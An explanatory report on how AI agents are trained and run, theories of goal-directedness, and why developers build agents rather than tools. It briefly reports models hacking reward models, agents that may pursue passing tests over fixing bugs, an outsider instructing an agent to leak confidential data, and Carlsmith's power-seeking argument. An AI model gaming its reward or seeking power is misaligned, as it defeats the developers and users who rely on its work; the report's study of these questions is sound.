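# Are current research directions leading quickly to highly capable AI agents, and can they be steered?

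## How today's AI agents are trained and run

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, observing the results as it goes. For example, a program that reads a faulty piece of software, edits it, runs the tests and edits it again is an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not. The leading agents of 2026 come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program called the scaffold passes observations to the model, runs the commands that the model outputs, and repeats these steps until the task ends.

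Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training produces systems with goals, how soon such systems could do the work of skilled people, and whether anyone could change the course of the research. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training rewards.

### Pretraining and human feedback

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, according to the models' June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Pretraining does not reward finishing a task. The model learns to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a question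 may be an answer or more questions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model of human preferences. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2022 with InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its researchers took the pretrained model GPT-3 and first fine-tuned it on responses that people had written. Labellers then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked the better one. From these comparisons the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. The standard way to fit it treats the chance that a person prefers response A to response B as

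P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every score would change nothing. OpenAI's team fixed the zero point by making the labellers' own demonstrations average 0.

The reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average of

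r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The second term penalizes π for drifting from π₀. On average it equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that engineers estimate this divergence by taking the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the tokens π has just generated. InstructGPT's full objective had one more term, weighted by γ, that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

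The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), unchecked training can exploit the flaws in that approximation until the model produces nonsense that scores well. How the penalty prevents this is clearest from the solution to the objective. Leaving the γ term aside, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

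which is the starting model with each response reweighted by its score. With β at 0.5, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A response to which the starting model gives no probability at all stays at zero. In theory, then, RLHF shifts the balance among things the model could already write. Real training only approximates this optimum.

InstructGPT's training also used very short episodes (rounds of acting and scoring). Each episode ended as soon as the reward model had scored the response, so training never exposed the model to the consequences of what it wrote.

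### Rewards from automatic checks

Some tasks can be scored without a model of human preferences, because a program can check whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. RL with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks like these to set the reward. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, brought the approach to wide attention. It was trained with RL to write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI published little about the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published much more in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025.

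DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, with a reward that added two rule-based scores, one for a correct final answer and one for correct formatting, chiefly putting the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to "hack" them during large-scale training by producing outputs that scored well without being good. Neither of the two rules rewarded length, but the average response grew longer during training because longer reasoning led to more correct answers, which were rewarded.

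DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, can train a model using little more than a reward for each attempt at a problem. The model attempts the same problem several times. The algorithm then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token of the passing attempts more likely and every token of the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

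DeepSeek trained the finished R1 with both rule-based and preference rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek ran RL on reasoning tasks with only rule-based rewards. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own outputs, and finished with a second round of RL that added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

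It is still unclear how much of the resulting skill is new. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites an experiment in which random and even incorrect rewards worked about as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. In those cases, at least, the training must have drawn out something the model had already learned in pretraining.

### Training on long tasks with tools

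The first language-model agents worked without this training. *ReAct* (October 2022) introduced a way of prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as looking something up through a Wikipedia interface. On question-answering and fact-checking tests, it beat prompts that elicited actions alone, and it did best when combined with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts on a set of simulated household tasks and traced the gains to the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the task at hand, rather than to the alternation of reasoning and actions. Even swapping in synonyms hurt performance.

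Developers now train models to act as agents. They build environments (a code repository, a copy of a website, a customer database with tools for changing it), let the model act there for many steps, and score the final state. Checking every step by hand would cost too much, so, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes, the practical alternative is a single automatically checkable reward for the whole episode. By 2025, Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, had built-in tool use and had been trained on verifiable rewards.

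When a long episode ends in a single reward, it is hard to tell which steps earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Realistic workflows take dozens of tool calls. If an agent makes forty and then passes the final test, the plain version of GRPO reinforces all forty, including the ones that wasted time. *ToolVerse* (2026) counts credit assignment among the main limits on this kind of training, along with the variety of environments and the complexity of the tool use, and estimates a separate value for each turn to address this problem. The arithmetic above also implies that a model that never completes a long task gets no signal at all, so developers typically fine-tune on examples before starting RL, as *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) observes.

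Good training examples of long tasks are scarce. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) takes them from pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit, discuss and revise, because the record of revisions shows how a long job unfolds. Other work uses small models to study training choices. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on a travel-planning task and varied several factors, including whether the reward came only at the end and how often the tools failed at random.

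It is hard to know how closely the leading companies follow these recipes. In its June card, Anthropic says only that "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" came after pretraining. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these cards as they appear, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the November models.

### One bug fix, step by step

A programmer might ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix an invoice export that crashes for customers who have no postcode. Codex would handle the request with the loop that OpenAI's Michael Bolin described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

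The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, the current folder and the programmer's request. The tools include a shell for running commands, a planning tool and web search, and the instructions state which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The model replies with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies a command, here one that runs the export's tests. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now includes an error message with a line number in a file, and the model outputs a command to display that file.

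The model then edits the code and reruns the tests. The crash is gone, but a second test fails because the invoice now prints "None" where the postcode should be. With that failure in its prompt, the model outputs a different edit, and all the tests pass. It then outputs a message to the programmer describing the change. The scaffold stops and hands control back when the model outputs a message instead of a tool call.

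The model in Codex produced the order of steps, the diagnosis and the second attempt from its training and the instructions in the prompt. Codex's loop has no rule that an edit must follow an error or that tests must follow an edit. The model did not access the disk directly. Claude Mythos 5 likewise "outputs text only", according to its system card, and software around the model turns that text into actions.

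The scaffold handles most of an agent's memory. In Codex, each request to the model is independent of earlier ones, so the scaffold resends the whole history every time and the prompt keeps growing. A single job can involve hundreds of tool calls and exceed the context window, the most text a model can process at once. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. Summaries lose details, and with GPT-6 Astra OpenAI introduced an alternative in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows.

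The scaffold also controls permissions. It can require a person's approval for every command or for none, and this setting largely determines the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person approving each step. Codex also has a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

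Both the scaffold and the model affect when an agent stops. The loop ends when the model produces a message, whether or not the bug is fixed. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section on the model's tendency to end turns before the work is done. Developers can try to correct this tendency with wording in the scaffold's prompt.

Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give some idea of how much the model and the scaffold each affect an agent's behaviour. On an internal test of unsafe behaviour while operating a computer, where lower is better, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with an automatic reviewer that can block actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% without the reviewer and 1.8% with it. Test results for an agent therefore always apply to a particular model in a particular scaffold.

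### What leading agents do in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs, and in Codex it can ask the user a question while continuing with work that does not depend on the answer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The newer model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

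Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are other agents that each do part of the job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before release, the underlying model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Results on ordinary paid work are lower but rising quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which dates from the start of September.

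### Three claims and their terms

Three claims are at issue. The first is that these training methods tend to produce goal-directed agents, meaning systems whose behaviour people can best predict by assuming that the system chooses actions to bring about some outcome. The second is that such agents are quickly becoming highly capable. The third is that funders, companies or governments can deliberately change the direction or pace of the research enough to substantially affect which systems get built and when.

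Some of these claims could be true and others false, just as a system can be capable without being autonomous or misaligned. Capability is what a system can get done, autonomy depends on how people deploy it, and misalignment means that it acts against what its developers or users want. The bug-fixing agent, for example, could be very capable and still wait for approval of every command. The loop alone does not establish whether training gives a model goals of its own, beyond the task in its prompt.

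This report calls an agent highly capable if it can reliably complete, unaided, research projects that would take a competent person a month. The agent would have to choose an approach, run the experiments, recover from dead ends and report results that hold up, including in fields where no automatic check can grade the work. A fixed definition is needed because common terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) shift in meaning. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition ties capability to autonomy, and testing it would take a survey of the whole economy, so the narrower standard is more useful here.

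The last condition matters. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem would take one person far more than a month, but the proof already existed and software could confirm each line. The evidence is weaker for open-ended research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The November card, in a passage about a biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, says Mythos 5.2 gave strong support for literature review and computational analysis but was poor at judging which ideas were new.

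"Quickly" means within about three years, by the end of 2029. Agents' capability is usually measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that they are predicted to complete at a stated success rate. A month of full-time work is roughly 160 hours.

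## What makes a system a goal-directed agent

A system is goal-directed to the degree that people can predict its actions by asking what it is trying to achieve. A coding agent chooses commands and reads their results, but this loop alone does not show that it has a goal. A program that typed random commands and displayed the output would run in the same loop, and nobody could predict its next command this way.

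Because this definition is based on prediction, researchers can use it to study a system's behaviour without settling whether the system has a mind. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard theory in philosophy defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, which is action that mental states such as goals can explain. Nobody knows whether AI systems have such states, and for this reason *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) questions whether they have agency.

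### Traits that people confuse with agency

Researchers have no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, according to *The AI Agent Index* (2025). Instead of choosing one, the index uses four features from Chan, Salganik and colleagues' *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). Each is a matter of degree:

- underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it
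- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time

A search engine scores low on these features. Someone using one to write a literature review has to type the queries, read the papers, follow the references and write the text. WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that could browse the web, did some of this work when given only the topic.

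The four features often occur together, but a system can have some without the others. A navigation app plans a journey hours ahead but does nothing to make the driver follow it. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without searching ahead, yet its moves are still easiest to understand as attempts to win. Capability is also separate, since a poor chess player tries to win but usually loses.

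A goal-directed system also doesn't need consistent aims. The essay *Is strong coherence anti-natural* defines strong coherence as roughly maximising a single fixed utility function (a rule that gives every state of the world a score). It argues that humans and animals instead have values that shift with the context. For example, a person who works on a report in the morning and a garden in the afternoon is goal-directed all day, even though the goal changes.

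### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy alone does not make a system an agent. Many factory robots are highly autonomous but affect only the product in front of them, and Chan and colleagues do not count these robots as agents. Mitchell and colleagues sort systems built on language models into five levels, according to how much of the program the model controls.

| Level | What the model determines | Who is in control |
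|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The person |
| Router | Which of several prewritten paths the program takes | The person sets how functions work, the system when they run |
| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what inputs | The person sets what functions do, the system how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue and what to do next | The person sets which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
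| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. For example, a malicious outsider could instruct an agent to send out confidential information, then use that information to pick further targets. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

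The last three words of that definition are important in 2026. Codex constantly writes and runs new code, which would put it on the bottom row of the table, but its sandbox and approval settings can keep it within constraints that people set beforehand.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Its five levels describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, covers an older scale that links higher autonomy to progress towards AGI. The two views are compatible in practice, because a developer can run a very capable model at any level, but few people would leave a poor one unsupervised for long.

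### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting an entity's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance is useful only for some entities. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, for example, but would still need Newton's laws to explain why it follows a parabola.

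Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compared two kinds of explanation for a system's actions. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" pursues a goal. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability that the goal-based explanations, averaged together, gave to the observed actions, and M_device is the same figure for the rule-based ones.

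The researchers tested this method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the goal-based explanations gave its path about 940 times the probability that the rule-based ones did. When it ran in circles, the rule-based explanations gave its path hundreds of millions of times the probability that the goal-based ones did. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a goal-directed system can be inefficient. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the method classed it as an agent only after the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal.

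The method considers only what a system actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that it could therefore mistake a lucky accident for a purpose. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well without trying to.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a company would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock in a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

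In the main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right to get cheese, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap. The mouse is an agent if it learns of the change and starts choosing left, but not if it keeps choosing right.

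Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the system includes the process that made it. If an engineer rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process. The same reasoning applies to most systems trained with reinforcement learning. The trained network is frozen and would need retraining to adapt, so the agent is usually the whole training process.

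MacDermott and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the test. It gives a yes-or-no answer, when a measure of degree would be more natural. It also requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the settings that can change, and without those labels the same mouse no longer counts as an agent.

### A formula for goal-directedness

Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a number instead. It measures how much better someone could predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random:

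MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour and U is the utility function representing the suspected goal. D stands for each decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The candidates π′ model a goal-seeker at every level of competence. Each achieves a certain average score on U and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula takes the accuracy of the candidate that best predicts the actual choices and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing.

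Suppose a mouse faces two doors and can smell which one has cheese behind it. It picks the cheese door 80% of the time, and U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single choice, the candidate models pick the cheese door with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β represents how strongly the mouse favours cheese. At β = 0 the mouse picks at random, and at β = ln 2, or about 0.69, it picks the cheese door 80% of the time, which fits exactly. The average log-probability of a correct prediction is then

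0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that picked at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure picks up any result too regular to be an accident.

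Scores add up over decisions, so a long task can provide much more evidence of a goal than a short one. Easy goals provide less evidence than hard ones. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the best possible behaviour, measured against the reward, scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 18.9 when it was four, because more ways of behaving would then succeed. The researchers also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. An agent's long-term aims should therefore show in its short-term behaviour.

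The measure is seriously limited for language models because its result depends on which outcomes the researcher chooses to measure. Any system that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal very little. A system could also get a misleadingly low score if it has an aim that nobody thought to measure.

### Six hard cases

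The accounts classify mice and rocks the same way but differ on systems closer to modern AI. Some of the classifications below come from the papers, and others follow from applying their definitions.

| Case | Does a goal predict it best? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | MEG score | Chan's four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Only with its designers included | High for room temperature | Direct impact, little else |
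| Chess engine | Yes | A search program could, a frozen network could not | High for winning | Strong, except for direct impact |
| Pretrained model continuing a villain's speech | Only within the story | No | Zero for events the text cannot affect | Weak |
| Chatbot | Partly | Partly, through its prompt | Depends on the outcome chosen | Moderate |
| Coding agent | Yes, during a task | Often, through its prompt | Probably high for passing tests | Strong on all four |
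| Group of agents | Possibly, as a whole | One agent or several, depending on the level of detail | Can cover their joint decisions | Can be strong as a whole |

The thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism ("start heating if it is cold") and its goal ("keep the room near 20 degrees") are about equally simple to describe. Describing a chess network's mechanism takes an enormous list of numbers, while describing its goal takes a few words. Whether a chess engine passes the adaptation test depends on how it works. If the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, a program that searches through possible moves could use the new rules immediately, while a frozen network would go on delivering checkmate.

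When a model writes a villain's speech, either the model or the character could be considered the agent. Knowing that the villain wants to burn down the city helps predict the next line, but it predicts very little about the model across many prompts, because the same model would continue a detective's speech just as readily. The text could still cause harm if a scaffold ran any commands that appeared in it, since the character's plan could then lead to real actions.

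Chatbots and coding agents are partial exceptions to the rule that a frozen network cannot adapt. A chatbot's answer changes if the prompt mentions that the user is eight years old, although its weights stay the same. A good coding agent would probably look for another way to test its work if it read a message that the test command now deletes customer records. It would then pass the adaptation test without retraining, at least for effects that appear in its prompt.

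It is harder to tell which goal such an agent has. "Make the tests pass" and "fix the bug" predict the same actions as long as the tests are good, so a MEG score from ordinary tasks would not tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's circumstances may help distinguish true goals from ones that correlate with them.

Whether a group of components acts as a single agent matters more now that one model can coordinate a thousand subagents. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose what to do. In a detailed model these are two agents, while in a coarser one they are a single agent that tries to influence its environment. A modeller who treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence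 its environment. Similarly, checking each subagent separately could miss a plan spread across several of them.

### Whether capable systems must have goals

Some researchers have argued that any sufficiently capable system will be goal-directed, whatever its design. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs this argument, which starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each trade it likes. A trader can swap its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving it with the same fruit and three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. A very capable system would presumably avoid such losses.

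The next step uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, the system acts as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The axioms are:

- completeness: for any two gambles, the system prefers one or finds them equally good
- transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle
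- independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles does not change which one it prefers
- continuity: no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough probability of it could never be outweighed

On this argument, a capable system will satisfy the axioms, so it will maximise a utility function and pursue goals.

Rohin Shah attacked the last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

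U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any system, we can define a utility function that gives the highest possible score to whatever the system does. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function, but it is not pursuing anything. We therefore cannot tell whether a system has goals by showing that it maximises some utility function.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) questions an earlier step. It argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that a system must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, so a separate argument is needed to show that violating them leaves a system worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of these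 axioms, finds compelling money pumps for the first three but makes a weaker case for continuity.

Completeness is the most disputed of these. A system might be unable to rank a book against a fruit basket, yet prefer a large basket to a small one. It might then trade a large basket for the book, and the book for a small basket, and end up worse off. It could prevent this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up, without ranking books against baskets. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states more precisely the general claim that incomplete preferences expose a system to such losses, and proves it false.

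A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which, as Grace puts it, coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour even if it does not guarantee it. If a system already cares about outcomes, circular choices leave it with less of what it wants, and training that scores outcomes will tend to remove such behaviour. It is still unclear how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, so the pressure only leads towards recognisable goals if the system's preferences already concern outcomes.

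Shah's objection is also why measures of goal-directedness need restrictions. MEG can exclude a system's own actions from the outcomes that a utility function scores, which rules out a function that rewards each twitch for being a twitch. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, which penalises a "goal" that just lists everything the system does. With these restrictions, whether a system is goal-directed becomes an empirical question, and the answer depends on what its developers built and what they trained it to do.

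## Why developers build agents rather than tools

Developers build agents largely because they expect customers to pay more for finished work than for advice on how to do it. That expectation rests on four premises. Many valuable tasks require a series of actions, each depending on the result of the last. Having a person approve every action costs money and slows the work. Unlike a system that only gives advice, one that acts can learn from the results. Companies and armies compete, so those that hand more of the work to agents will tend to outdo the rest. If these premises are true, agents will spread even if most people think tools are safer.

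A tool, in this debate, is an AI system that answers, predicts or recommends and leaves the acting to people.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He objected that the institute, a charity worried about AI with harmful goals, assumed advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

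Karnofsky argued that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. He thought the tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all software could already run this way.

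Programmers can still separate the two steps in today's agents by having the scaffold hold each command for approval. A driver using Google Maps needs only one route, but fixing a bug may take forty commands, each chosen based on the previous output, and in tool mode somebody has to approve every command.

Karnofsky partly foresaw this. He suggested that people could gradually let a tool collect data without review, once particular steps had been shown to work as intended. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that security measures would be needed to stop them, which concedes that competition might favour agents. The essay *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to run it as an agent.

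### Gwern's economic claim

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky, makes an economic claim and a separate claim about intelligence. The evidence for the two is quite different.

The economic claim is that people who check an AI's decisions become the slowest part of the process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If people account for a share h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

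1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Making the program ten times faster would speed up trading by a factor of only 1.8, and an infinitely fast program would double the trading speed.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that from around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because a lost game does little damage. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

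### What checking costs

How much checking is worth paying for depends on what mistakes cost. As a made-up example, suppose a task takes 40 steps, a person's time costs $1 a minute, running the model costs $2, and one run in ten contains a serious mistake. Someone who approves every step spends a minute on each and catches 80% of these mistakes, which then cost $2 each to correct. Someone who reviews only the finished work spends ten minutes and catches half of them in time, and these cost $30 each to correct.

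| Average cost per task | Assistant checked at each step | Agent checked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Person's time | $40.00 | $10.00 |
| Running the model | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Correcting the mistakes caught | $0.16 | $1.50 |
| Uncaught mistakes, at $200 each | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| Total | $46.16 | $23.50 |
| Total if an uncaught mistake costs $5,000 | $142.16 | $263.50 |

The agent costs about half as much as the other method when an uncaught mistake costs $200, and nearly twice as much when it costs $5,000. The two methods break even at about $955. If a better model makes a serious mistake in only one run in fifty, the break-even point rises to nearly $5,000, so more reliable models make it worthwhile to give agents work in which mistakes are more expensive.

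The result also depends on whether the person pays attention. If someone approving 40 steps gets bored and catches only half the mistakes, the agent is $28.60 cheaper, whatever a mistake costs. Developers can compromise by requiring approval only for steps that could do lasting damage, such as deleting records or sending a payment. Approving two such steps would add $2 to the cost of the agent.

### Whether agents also learn better

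Gwern argues that agents, besides saving labour, reason and learn better than tools. A system that chooses its own data can learn from much less of it. Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range that still contains the answer takes ten. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

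The essay also contains a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only report an answer, which makes it a tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Many of the "actions" in Gwern's examples take place inside the system. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Language models use it even when they only answer questions. These examples are good evidence that a system benefits from choosing what to compute, but much weaker evidence that it has to act outside itself, such as by sending emails or moving money.

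Language models provide mixed evidence about how much a model needs to act in order to learn. GPT-3 learned from a fixed body of text, without acting, and Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate agents afterwards. DeepSeek's R1, however, got better at reasoning by attempting problems and being scored on the results. After release, though, a model's weights are normally frozen, so acting teaches it little that lasts.

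### Carlsmith's three reasons

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considered a narrower class of systems, those that plan using a model of the world good enough to represent what they could do with more power. It gave three reasons to expect people to build them.

Developers build agents mainly because agents are useful. Running an experiment or selling a product seems to require, or at least benefit from, predicting what different actions would lead to and choosing among them. Planning systems may also be the cheapest to make with the available techniques, even for tasks that don't need planning. Carlsmith compares this to a world where the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, so companies have an incentive to make flammable tables although nobody wants a table that burns. Finally, planning might emerge in any sufficiently sophisticated system, whether or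 not its designers intended it.

Carlsmith put the most weight on usefulness, and customers' current spending on coding agents supports his view. Available techniques probably matter nearly as much in 2026. A developer can train one general model in many environments and sell it for thousands of jobs, while a narrow tool for each job would need its own data and training. The by-product argument explains less about why companies build agents today, because they now deliberately train models to act. It matters more for whether a system designed as a tool would remain one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues both that AI companies pursue agents because their users want them and that models tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective.

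Carlsmith is cautious about his own argument because he thinks people have often been wrong to assume that machines will need the same abilities humans use for a task. For example, one might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of what is going on around them, but they have worked with little of it.

### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that people could get everything they want from AI without building one broad agent. He observed that people value services, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and that no single service needs every skill. When a new need arises, AI systems that specialise in developing AI can produce another service to meet it. The collection could then be as general as any AGI, although each part does a limited job.

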